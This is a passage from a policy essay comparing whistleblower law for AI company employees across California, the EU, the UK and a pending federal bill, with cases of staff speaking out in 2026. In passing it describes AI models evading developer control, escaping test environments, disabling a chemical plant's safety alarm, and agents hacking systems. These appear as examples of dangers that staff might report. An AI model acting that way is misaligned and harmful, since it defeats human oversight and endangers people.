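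| Required belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | Reasonable belief |
| Remedies | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 | Set by each member state, with full compensation and interim relief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| Contracts | May not prevent a protected report | May not prevent a protected report | Cannot waive the right, even through an arbitration clause | Cannot waive the right, even through an arbitration clause |

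### California's two laws

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

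The engineer who foresaw the break-out would have trouble meeting that test. A model evading control is on the list, but she would need reason to expect a disaster far larger than an intrusion into one company's systems. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this threshold. This is only partly right, because the act also protects reports that the developer has violated the act itself, with no minimum number of deaths.

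SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about how well they follow it. If the company's framework had promised the unfinished test in the earlier example, skipping it could now violate state law, where before it would only have broken a promise. A member of the safety team could then report it to the Attorney General under SB 53.

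The engineer may not be on the safety team, though, and SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. She can fall back on California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute, including SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition therefore hurts her most when the danger breaks no law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers S. 1792 because it would protect more people for a wider range of disclosures, and that preference is plainly correct for dangers of this kind.

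SB 53 also requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports from covered employees, send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation, and normally pass disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so on this point the statute offers covered employees more than the policy does.

### Europe's directive and the AI Office

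The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Contractors, unpaid trainees and rejected applicants can qualify, as can colleagues who help with the report. Staff may report to an authority without telling their employer first. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

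Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to reports of infringements of that act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to write to the Office anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. For more than eight months, the Office was therefore inviting reports about the AI Act from staff whom the Directive did not yet protect, unless another EU law applied.

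The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law rather than of danger as such, but the AI Act makes it a breach to leave many dangers unaddressed. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. An employee who believes that her company has ignored a serious risk in a model on the EU market can probably report this as a failure to mitigate it. This would be harder before the model reached the market, because the Act largely exempts research and testing at that stage. Each member state also implements the Directive through its own employment law, which offers little protection to an engineer whom an American company dismisses in San Francisco.

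### What S. 1792 would protect

The Institute for Law & AI traces S. 1792 partly to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill's main innovation is its definition of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI and any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer who foresaw the break-out could rely on this definition if her managers had heard her warning and gone ahead anyway.

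Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose such a danger. The text is a little narrower, because it protects a report that someone has failed to respond properly to the danger. An engineer who goes to an agency before her managers have had a chance to act might not qualify. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so most careful employees would be covered, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

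The bill also protects reports of lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, a concern that executives and safety staff usually share. It covers former employees and independent contractors. Contractors were in the original text, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The bill protects reports to managers, so a worker would not lose protection by reporting to the company first, but it does not protect reports to the press.

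In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues say that the bill of that name meets most of the requirements of good legislation but does not cover some of the best-placed witnesses, including evaluators contracted to test models. It also does not cover reports of breaches of state AI law. If a company skipped a test required by California's SB 53, the federal bill would protect a report of this only if the omission also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

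A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and ask for a jury trial. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents this as an escape from long administrative delays, and gives the time limit for filing as at least three years. That may be too hopeful, because the bill's limits of three to ten years apply to the court action, which a worker can reach only through the department. For the complaint to the department, the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation law that allows 90 days. Unless Congress clarifies this, a worker who relied on the longer limits could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the case.

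The bill's remedies include double back pay but do not mention shares that would have vested had the worker stayed. A court could still include those shares in damages or order another suitable remedy, and whether it does so could matter more than the salary to many employees at AI companies.

### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Grassley does not chair, and it stayed there. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, and that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

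Grassley then tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September he tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still lists it as pending on 5 November.

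S. 1792 will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee. Adding it to the defence bill offers a last chance before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to that bill at the start of December, but that the ones attracting attention concerned chip exports. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers in January, so Grassley will lose his chairmanship. S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties, so it could survive that change better than most bills.

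### Federal bills that would displace state law

Congress could also leave staff with less protection than they have now. Several proposals would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. President Trump had already signed an executive order in December 2025 telling agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules, but Florida's Republican governor pointed out that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

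The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, included some whistleblower protections but would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte and Trahan later split it up and moved the safety rules for large models into the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November she was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would have displaced SB 53. After safety advocates criticized it, the company's head of federal affairs said Anthropic would change the wording on pre-emption.

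For whistleblowers, the loss would vary by state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's. Workers there rely on Labor Law section 740, a general statute that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even when no law has been broken. They must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in 2025. A federal law aimed at how companies develop AI would probably leave these general statutes in place, even if it overrode the Illinois frontier law, SB 315.

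California's general law would probably survive as well, but it protects only reports of a breach. What replaces a state law therefore matters more to staff than whether Congress overrides it. If Congress removed the safety duties in SB 53 without replacing them, staff could still report violations, but far fewer safety problems would count as violations. In a coalition letter against pre-emption, Transparency International U.S. (2025) lists state safety standards first among the protections it expects whistleblowers to lose. The FRONTIER Act would impose replacement duties, including incident reports and outside review, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes a senior OpenAI executive in support of the audits. Staff could report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5 because it would be a breach of federal law.

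### The securities regulator's rule on gagging

American law already has one strong rule against contracts that keep employees from talking to government, but it covers only possible securities violations. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about such a violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

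The SEC first enforced the rule against an agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering contractor, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without its legal department's permission. KBR paid $130,000 even though the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting. In 2023 the agency applied the rule to separation agreements at Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, so OpenAI is not exempt merely because it has no stock-market listing.

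In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements contained no exception for reports to the agency, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. They asked the agency to examine every agreement OpenAI had used and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. If OpenAI's agreements did contain the alleged terms, the terms look worse than KBR's statement, because they applied to ordinary employment and not just internal investigations.

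The rule's weakness is that it covers only reports about securities. A report about a dangerous model qualifies only if the company has misled investors about the model. This condition may become easier to meet as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who knew that the filing misdescribed the company's safeguards could report this as a securities matter. If the listing goes ahead, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also protect Anthropic's staff when they report investor fraud, whether inside the company or to the government.

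### Who has to prove what

A right against retaliation does little to protect a worker who cannot prove retaliation, and in many American employment cases she bears nearly all the burden of proof. Once the employer gives a lawful reason for the dismissal, she must show that the reason is false and that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Most of the evidence is in the employer's files and her former managers' memories.

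Whistleblower statutes often use a different rule, which Congress applied to airline staff in 2000 and S. 1792 would copy. The worker must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, though not necessarily the main one. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about a financial whistleblower under the same test, the Supreme Court held that the worker does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. SB 53 and section 1102.5 divide the burden of proof in a similar way. The EU Directive goes further and presumes retaliation once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm.

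OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows how much protected reporting to government could matter. Weeks earlier, she had objected to the launch of an "adult mode", according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections or her child-safety concerns. She denies the allegation.

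If she sued, she would first have to show that the law protected what she had said. SB 53 would not help her, because harm to children from adult content isn't a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Under section 1102.5, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting minors, and her claim would fail if she had only said the product was bad. If S. 1792 had been in force, she could have argued instead that the company was failing to respond to a specific danger to public health or safety. Raising such problems was part of her job, but in California that would not matter, because section 1102.5 protects reports employees make as part of their duties.

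She would then have to connect her objections to the dismissal. Timing helps, and for some protected reports California law presumes retaliation if the employer punishes the worker within 90 days. Her lawyers would also want to know who made the decision, what they had written about her objections, and whether the discrimination complaint came before or after she objected.

OpenAI would answer with the male employee's complaint, the record of its investigation, and evidence of how it had treated other people accused of the same thing. If the evidence against her was strong and the company had dismissed others for similar conduct, OpenAI should win, even if some executives were delighted to see her go. If the evidence was weak, or the company had a history of letting others off with a warning, it should lose. Both accounts could be partly true, in which case the burden of proof decides who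 wins.

None of this establishes what happened in January, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over the file and question both sides under oath, which no colleague or journalist can do. Private arbitration would keep most of that evidence from the public, so S. 1792's ban on arbitration clauses signed in advance matters more than it might seem. The bill also has a gap here. It expressly applies the easier burden of proof to complaints before the Department of Labor but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat it for cases in court. Judges would probably use the same test, but adding one sentence to the bill would avoid years of litigation over it.

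### Objections to the government route

Courts have given some content to "substantial and specific danger", a phrase with a long history in the law protecting federal employees. This partly answers companies' worry that the phrase is too vague and that any disgruntled engineer could claim to have seen such a danger. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and a busy parkway safe. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court said that judges should look at how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. In 2011 the board that hears such cases ordered the government to reinstate her. The standard can therefore protect a warning about a disaster that has not happened, though Chambers waited more than six years after her dismissal for that order.

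Vagueness may harm AI staff more than their employers. Many of them fear dangers that are severe but uncertain and some years away, and claims about such dangers are the weakest under this test. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A judge would probably find that too general. A report that a particular model had escaped its test environment twice, and that its developer planned to run the same test again on Monday, would be much more likely to pass.

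The burden on employers is a more serious objection to S. 1792 than its supporters usually admit. The bill's definition of an employer covers almost any business that pays a worker, and its definition of AI is broad, so a bank or a supermarket chain could face claims over software unrelated to frontier models. Even a groundless claim costs money to defend against. Managers may also hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has recently filed a report, since they would need clear and convincing evidence that they would have done so anyway. Airlines have faced the same standard of proof for a quarter of a century, and it mostly favors employers that keep honest records. Congress could still reduce the burden by limiting the danger provision to companies that develop advanced models, without weakening protection for the engineer who foresaw the break-out.

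The American proposals are weakest on what happens after a report arrives. The United States has no general AI regulator, so a worker relying on S. 1792 would have to work out who the "appropriate regulatory official" was. The Department of Labor would judge whether the company had retaliated, which requires no expertise in AI, but not whether the model was dangerous. The government's AI standards centre has technical staff but issues voluntary guidance. S. 1792 does not require any agency to read or answer a safety report, whereas the EU's deadlines at least require a reply. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes requirements for agencies in its guide to drafting such laws, and Congress would do well to adopt similar ones.

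An official who understands the problem may still have political reasons to ignore or exaggerate it. President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026, while Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Officials might ignore reports about a company they favour, or use reports to attack one they dislike. The long list of recipients in S. 1792 partly addresses this, since a worker who distrusts an agency could go to a member of Congress from either party. Under SB 53, a covered employee could report the same concern to California's Attorney General, who answers to different voters.

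## The case for a right to speak to the public

A manager or an official can do nothing about a warning, and the employee who gave it may never learn why. Supporters of a right to speak publicly want employees to have another option when this happens.

Supporters of this right also think publicity works faster than regulation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that developers fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle to hire and keep the people they need. His examples include Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company agreed to reword within weeks after fierce criticism online. But Wiblin says the promised changes, as far as Anthropic had described them, still would not let states halt dangerous training, which was the point he cared about most.

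### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements began. Seven gave their names, but of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. All four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that current staff had withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

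The signatories argued that developers know much about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. They added that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI that February, explained which information each principle covers. The table combines his account with the letter.

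| | What the company would promise | Information covered |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 1 | Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity | Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential |
| Principle 2 | To provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
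| Principle 3 | To let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| Principle 4 | Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern |

Saunders counts all non-public information as confidential, but reserves "trade secrets" for information that would help another organisation copy the system. If managers said in meetings that they did not care whether a model's decisions were fair, their remarks would be confidential but not trade secrets, because they would not help a competitor copy the model.

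Principle 4 goes furthest. In it, the signatories defended publishing confidential information, but only while a company has no adequate anonymous process for reaching all the recipients in Principle 2, or after that process has failed. They accepted that once such a process exists, staff should use it first. Saunders gives the example of a company that promises to answer anonymous concerns within 30 days. An employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. He disapproves of an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

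Principle 3, as Saunders reads it, seems to let staff publish a confidential fact at any time if it isn't a trade secret, but Principle 4 would have them go through the process first. He concedes that the principles are "not fully precise". The stricter reading is probably closer to what the signatories meant, since they wrote that any report "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily".

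OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). Those channels do not meet the letter's condition, and OpenAI's 2026 policy doesn't clearly meet it either, because Compliance still decides which safety concerns reach the committee. Under the letter's terms, OpenAI staff may therefore still take their concerns to the public, although OpenAI treats leaking to the media as misconduct. The letter also does not specify who decides that a process has failed, and an employee and her employer will rarely agree on this.

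### Opinions, risks and confidential facts

An AI developer's employee who speaks in public may be doing one of three different things, though people often call any public criticism by AI staff whistleblowing.

An employee who speaks to the public may be giving an opinion. While he worked at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote in a post, reproduced on the blog thezvi, that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. He shared his belief without revealing anything about OpenAI's systems.

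An employee who speaks publicly may be describing a risk without giving away secrets. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning a way to ensure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend (Fortune, 2026). The public can learn something about Anthropic's position from this statement, but it would not help a rival build a model. A similar statement might still breach a strictly worded confidentiality agreement if the company had never said such a thing publicly, and a junior employee would have more reason to worry about that than Hubinger.

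Or she may be revealing a confidential fact, such as the result of an unpublished test or a decision to launch despite that result. Confidentiality agreements most clearly forbid disclosing such facts, and outsiders would often need them most to check her warning.

Whistleblower law gives the least help to people who voice opinions, the kind of speech that contracts restrict least. British law protects disclosures of information, and in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that a statement needs enough factual content to be capable of showing one of the wrongs the law lists. Balesni's estimate would almost certainly fail that test. In much of the United States, too, an employer can dismiss someone for an opinion that breaches no contract. The letter's first principle therefore matters even where the law already protects whistleblowers.

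### Public disclosure as a last resort

British law sorts disclosures into tiers, with stricter requirements the further a worker goes outside her employer. The rules come from the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added them to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several wrongs, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law, and a future danger counts if it is likely.

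She can tell her employer on that basis alone. She can also tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that what she says is substantially true.

To tell a newspaper, a customer or the public, she must again reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be doing it for personal gain. She must also meet one of three conditions:

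- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence.

Even then, going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, what her employer or the regulator did about any earlier report, and whether she followed the company's procedure. If the problem is exceptionally serious, she need not meet the three conditions, but the other requirements still apply. A contract cannot take these rights away. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

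In 2013, Parliament removed a further requirement, that the worker act in good faith. A grudge no longer disqualifies her from protection, though a tribunal can reduce her compensation for it.

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a worker who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and seeing no appropriate action within the Directive's three- or six-month limit. She can go public without waiting if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

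An employee who speaks to the public, like one who reports to an authority, must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and the information must concern a breach of EU law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the company complies with the letter of the rule.

### One case under both laws

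Suppose a developer sells a model that chemical plants use to operate their control software. A test engineer finds that in 3 of 200 trials the model switched off a safety alarm that was interrupting its work. Her manager accepts the result, schedules a fix for the next version, due in four months, and decides not to tell the customers.

If the engineer works in London, she doesn't need to identify a law that the company has broken, because she reasonably believes that people at the plants are in danger. The law already protected her report to her manager, which also satisfies one of the three conditions for going public. She would then have to persuade a tribunal that going public was reasonable. Her case is stronger because the danger is serious and continuing, and the company plans to leave it in place for four months. If a prescribed regulator covers safety at the plants and she never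 contacted it, that would probably count against her. A tribunal would also find it easier to accept a warning to the plants than one to a newspaper, since the plants can turn the model off.

In Paris, her disclosure would first have to concern a breach of EU law. If the model is among the most capable general-purpose ones, the developer may have failed in its duty under the AI Act to mitigate systemic risk; otherwise she might have to rely on product-safety rules. Article 15 ordinarily requires her to report to an authority and wait before going public, so telling her manager would not be enough. But because the plants are using the model now and an accident could do irreversible damage, she would have a good argument for going public at once.

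Suppose the model is not yet on sale and the launch is five weeks away. The London engineer is in much the same position as before, provided she can show that the danger is likely. The Paris engineer is much worse off, because the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market, an authority could take three months to respond, and a danger five weeks away may not count as imminent. EU law is often more generous to whistleblowers than British law, but the British rules suit AI better here because they can protect an engineer who speaks out before a dangerous launch, when it is best to stop it.

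Both engineers would have to act before knowing whether a court would agree with them. An engineer in San Francisco would have less law to rely on, because neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill, S. 1792, protects disclosures to the press.

### What staff said publicly in 2026

In early March, OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company's new contract with the Pentagon. Before the deal, 96 employees had signed an open letter asking OpenAI's leaders to keep refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Gizmodo). Afterwards, Leo Gao, who works on alignment, accused the company on X of "window dressing" to make its limits on military use look stronger than they were (Fortune (2026)). According to KVIA, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he did not think the deal was "worth it", but later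 said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, wanted independent lawyers to examine revised contract language that Sam Altman had announced within days of the deal. Staff criticism may have contributed to the revision, but so may pressure from customers, as Fortune also describes signs that they were switching to Anthropic in protest.

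On 28 July, employees of several leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder pointed out that the statement did not call for a pause. A saved copy of the launch-day list shows 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

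The statement is weak evidence that staff can safely criticise their employers. It contained no accusations against any company and revealed no secrets. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aims. Even so, 267 people on the launch-day list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from journalists or the government, but that is surprisingly many for a statement their bosses agreed with.

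The statement's vocabulary spread quickly. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They cited the alarming behaviour of recent models as their reason, so the staff statement may have influenced their wording more than their motives.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune. Hubinger and another current Anthropic employee publicly confirmed some of what he had said. KJZZ reports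 that the resignation caught lawmakers' attention, and on 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. But the summer's hacks by OpenAI's agents had already put both companies under pressure, so the effect of the post can't be separated from that of the hacks.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the equity made him more believable. His case also suggests that if disclosure depends on resignations, the public will mostly hear from people who can afford to resign, and will lose each of them as an inside source the moment they speak.

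Current staff kept speaking too. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In October, OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni and Wang. The company says its reasons had nothing to do with speaking out, but the three dispute those reasons. Wang had questioned the Pentagon contract seven months earlier and kept her job then, which is some evidence for the company's account but may do little to reassure colleagues deciding whether to post something similar.

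### Mistaken alarms, leaks and candour

Insiders can be wrong, and their jobs make their mistakes more persuasive. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Coxon's warning was also less precise than it sounded. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger called him correct, but Hubinger's own estimate was a chance of more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. Their agreement is good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that those people are right.

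The public also hears from a skewed sample of employees, because satisfied ones have little reason to post. Wang guessed that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", by then nearly 1,400, made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading developers. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or been afraid.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* similarly complained in 2024 that the Right to Warn group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is fair, but the signatories were asking companies to stop punishing people for disclosing confidential details, so they could hardly disclose such details themselves. If the public wants better evidence from insiders, the rules have to let insiders provide it. The British and EU tests handle error sensibly. They protect a worker who had good reason to believe what she said, even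 if she turns out to be wrong, but not one who spread a rumour. A company can also use its press office to answer a false alarm with the facts.

Leaks to rivals are harder to deal with, since nobody can take back a newspaper article. Most warnings don't require technical detail. The engineer in the chemical-plant case can say that the model sometimes disables alarms without publishing anything that would help a competitor build the model. But sometimes describing the danger reveals the secret. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. The three dismissed researchers deny being the source. The public has an obvious interest in knowing about these designs, but competitors also learn what OpenAI is trying.

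Saunders has a partial answer for such cases. An independent organisation would receive the details in confidence and tell the public only that it had heard several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Rivals would learn little, but the public would have to trust the organisation's judgement without seeing the details, so this could work only if the organisation had a strong reputation and did not depend on the developer for money.

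The remaining objection is that people stop speaking freely at work if a colleague might quote them in public. Managers may also tell fewer people about problems, leaving fewer people able to fix them. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it defended the October dismissals, saying its work required "a high degree of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Coxon's post illustrates the problem, because he published what colleagues had told him privately, although he named nobody.

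Yet in the same statement OpenAI said its internal debates were daily and "often spirited and highly critical". Its staff had by then been criticising it in public for months, so open criticism does not seem to have silenced anyone. Punishment can also damage candour, as the dismissed researchers warned. The objection is strongest against publishing private conversations and much weaker against revealing a test result or a launch decision. A rule could protect an employee who reveals that her company launched a model after it failed a test, but not if she also publishes what each colleague said in the meeting.

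## The case for duties graded by seniority and role

If a vice-president at an AI developer posts that the company's new model is unsafe, most readers will assume she has seen the test results. Some will take the post as a hint that the company is about to withdraw the model. An engineer who posts the same sentence is one worried employee among many. The vice-president could also have objected in the meeting that approved the launch, and perhaps stopped it, whereas the engineer may not have known about the meeting.

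Supporters of graded duties think senior staff should accept tighter limits on public comment than junior staff. They would also require senior staff to report serious dangers, but let junior staff choose whether to report them.

A duty can also help the person who bears it. A safety lead who merely has a right to go over her manager's head looks disloyal when she uses it, but if the rules require it, she can tell him she has no choice. This is probably the best argument for graded duties, because most protections that AI staff have or are asking for are permissions, and each employee must decide alone whether to use them.

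Reporting inside the company, to government and to the public each have the support of a company policy, a bill or an open letter. Graded duties for AI developers seem to have no comparable support, so anyone who wants a full scheme has to put one together from separate pieces.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government could reduce the risks if it took over the building of AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of a new model.

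Most of these duties depend on what people know and can do. The technical teams must report because they will see a danger first, even though they are junior to almost everyone who receives their reports. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system dating from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could forward it to its final recipients. Similarly, a developer could let any engineer raise an alarm but have others decide how to respond.

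### Civil servants and politics

For decades, governments have restricted some employees' political speech more than others', mainly to keep party politics out of public administration. In the United States, the Hatch Act divides federal executive-branch staff into two categories, described in the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. Most are "less restricted" and may campaign for a candidate in their own time, but they may not stand in a partisan election, raise money for a party or campaign at work. "Further restricted" employees may not campaign for a party's candidates or help to run a party, even in their own time. They may still vote, give money, attend rallies and, off duty, express opinions about candidates and issues.

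The further restricted category includes career members of the Senior Executive Service (the top layer of permanent officials), administrative law judges, and staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other bodies, however junior. An FBI clerk therefore faces tighter rules than a manager at the Department of Agriculture who ranks just below the senior executives. Officials whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent are outside the category, even when they run one of the listed agencies. Congress evidently considered which jobs lose public trust when their holders look partisan, and treated rank as only one sign of that.

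The UK government's *Civil Service Management Code* (2016) divides civil servants into three groups according to how freely they may take part in politics. Staff in industrial and non-office grades are "politically free". Members of the Senior Civil Service, the levels just below it and the Fast Stream, a training programme for future leaders, are "politically restricted". Those in the restricted group may not take part in national politics, which includes speaking publicly or writing to the press on matters of national political controversy, and they need permission for local politics. Everyone else needs permission for both, unless the department has already given it to their whole grade or area.

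Departments should normally refuse permission only when a post is sensitive, for example because its holder advises ministers, regularly speaks for the department, or makes decisions about members of the public who may know the holder's politics. A department that refuses must explain why, and the civil servant can appeal.

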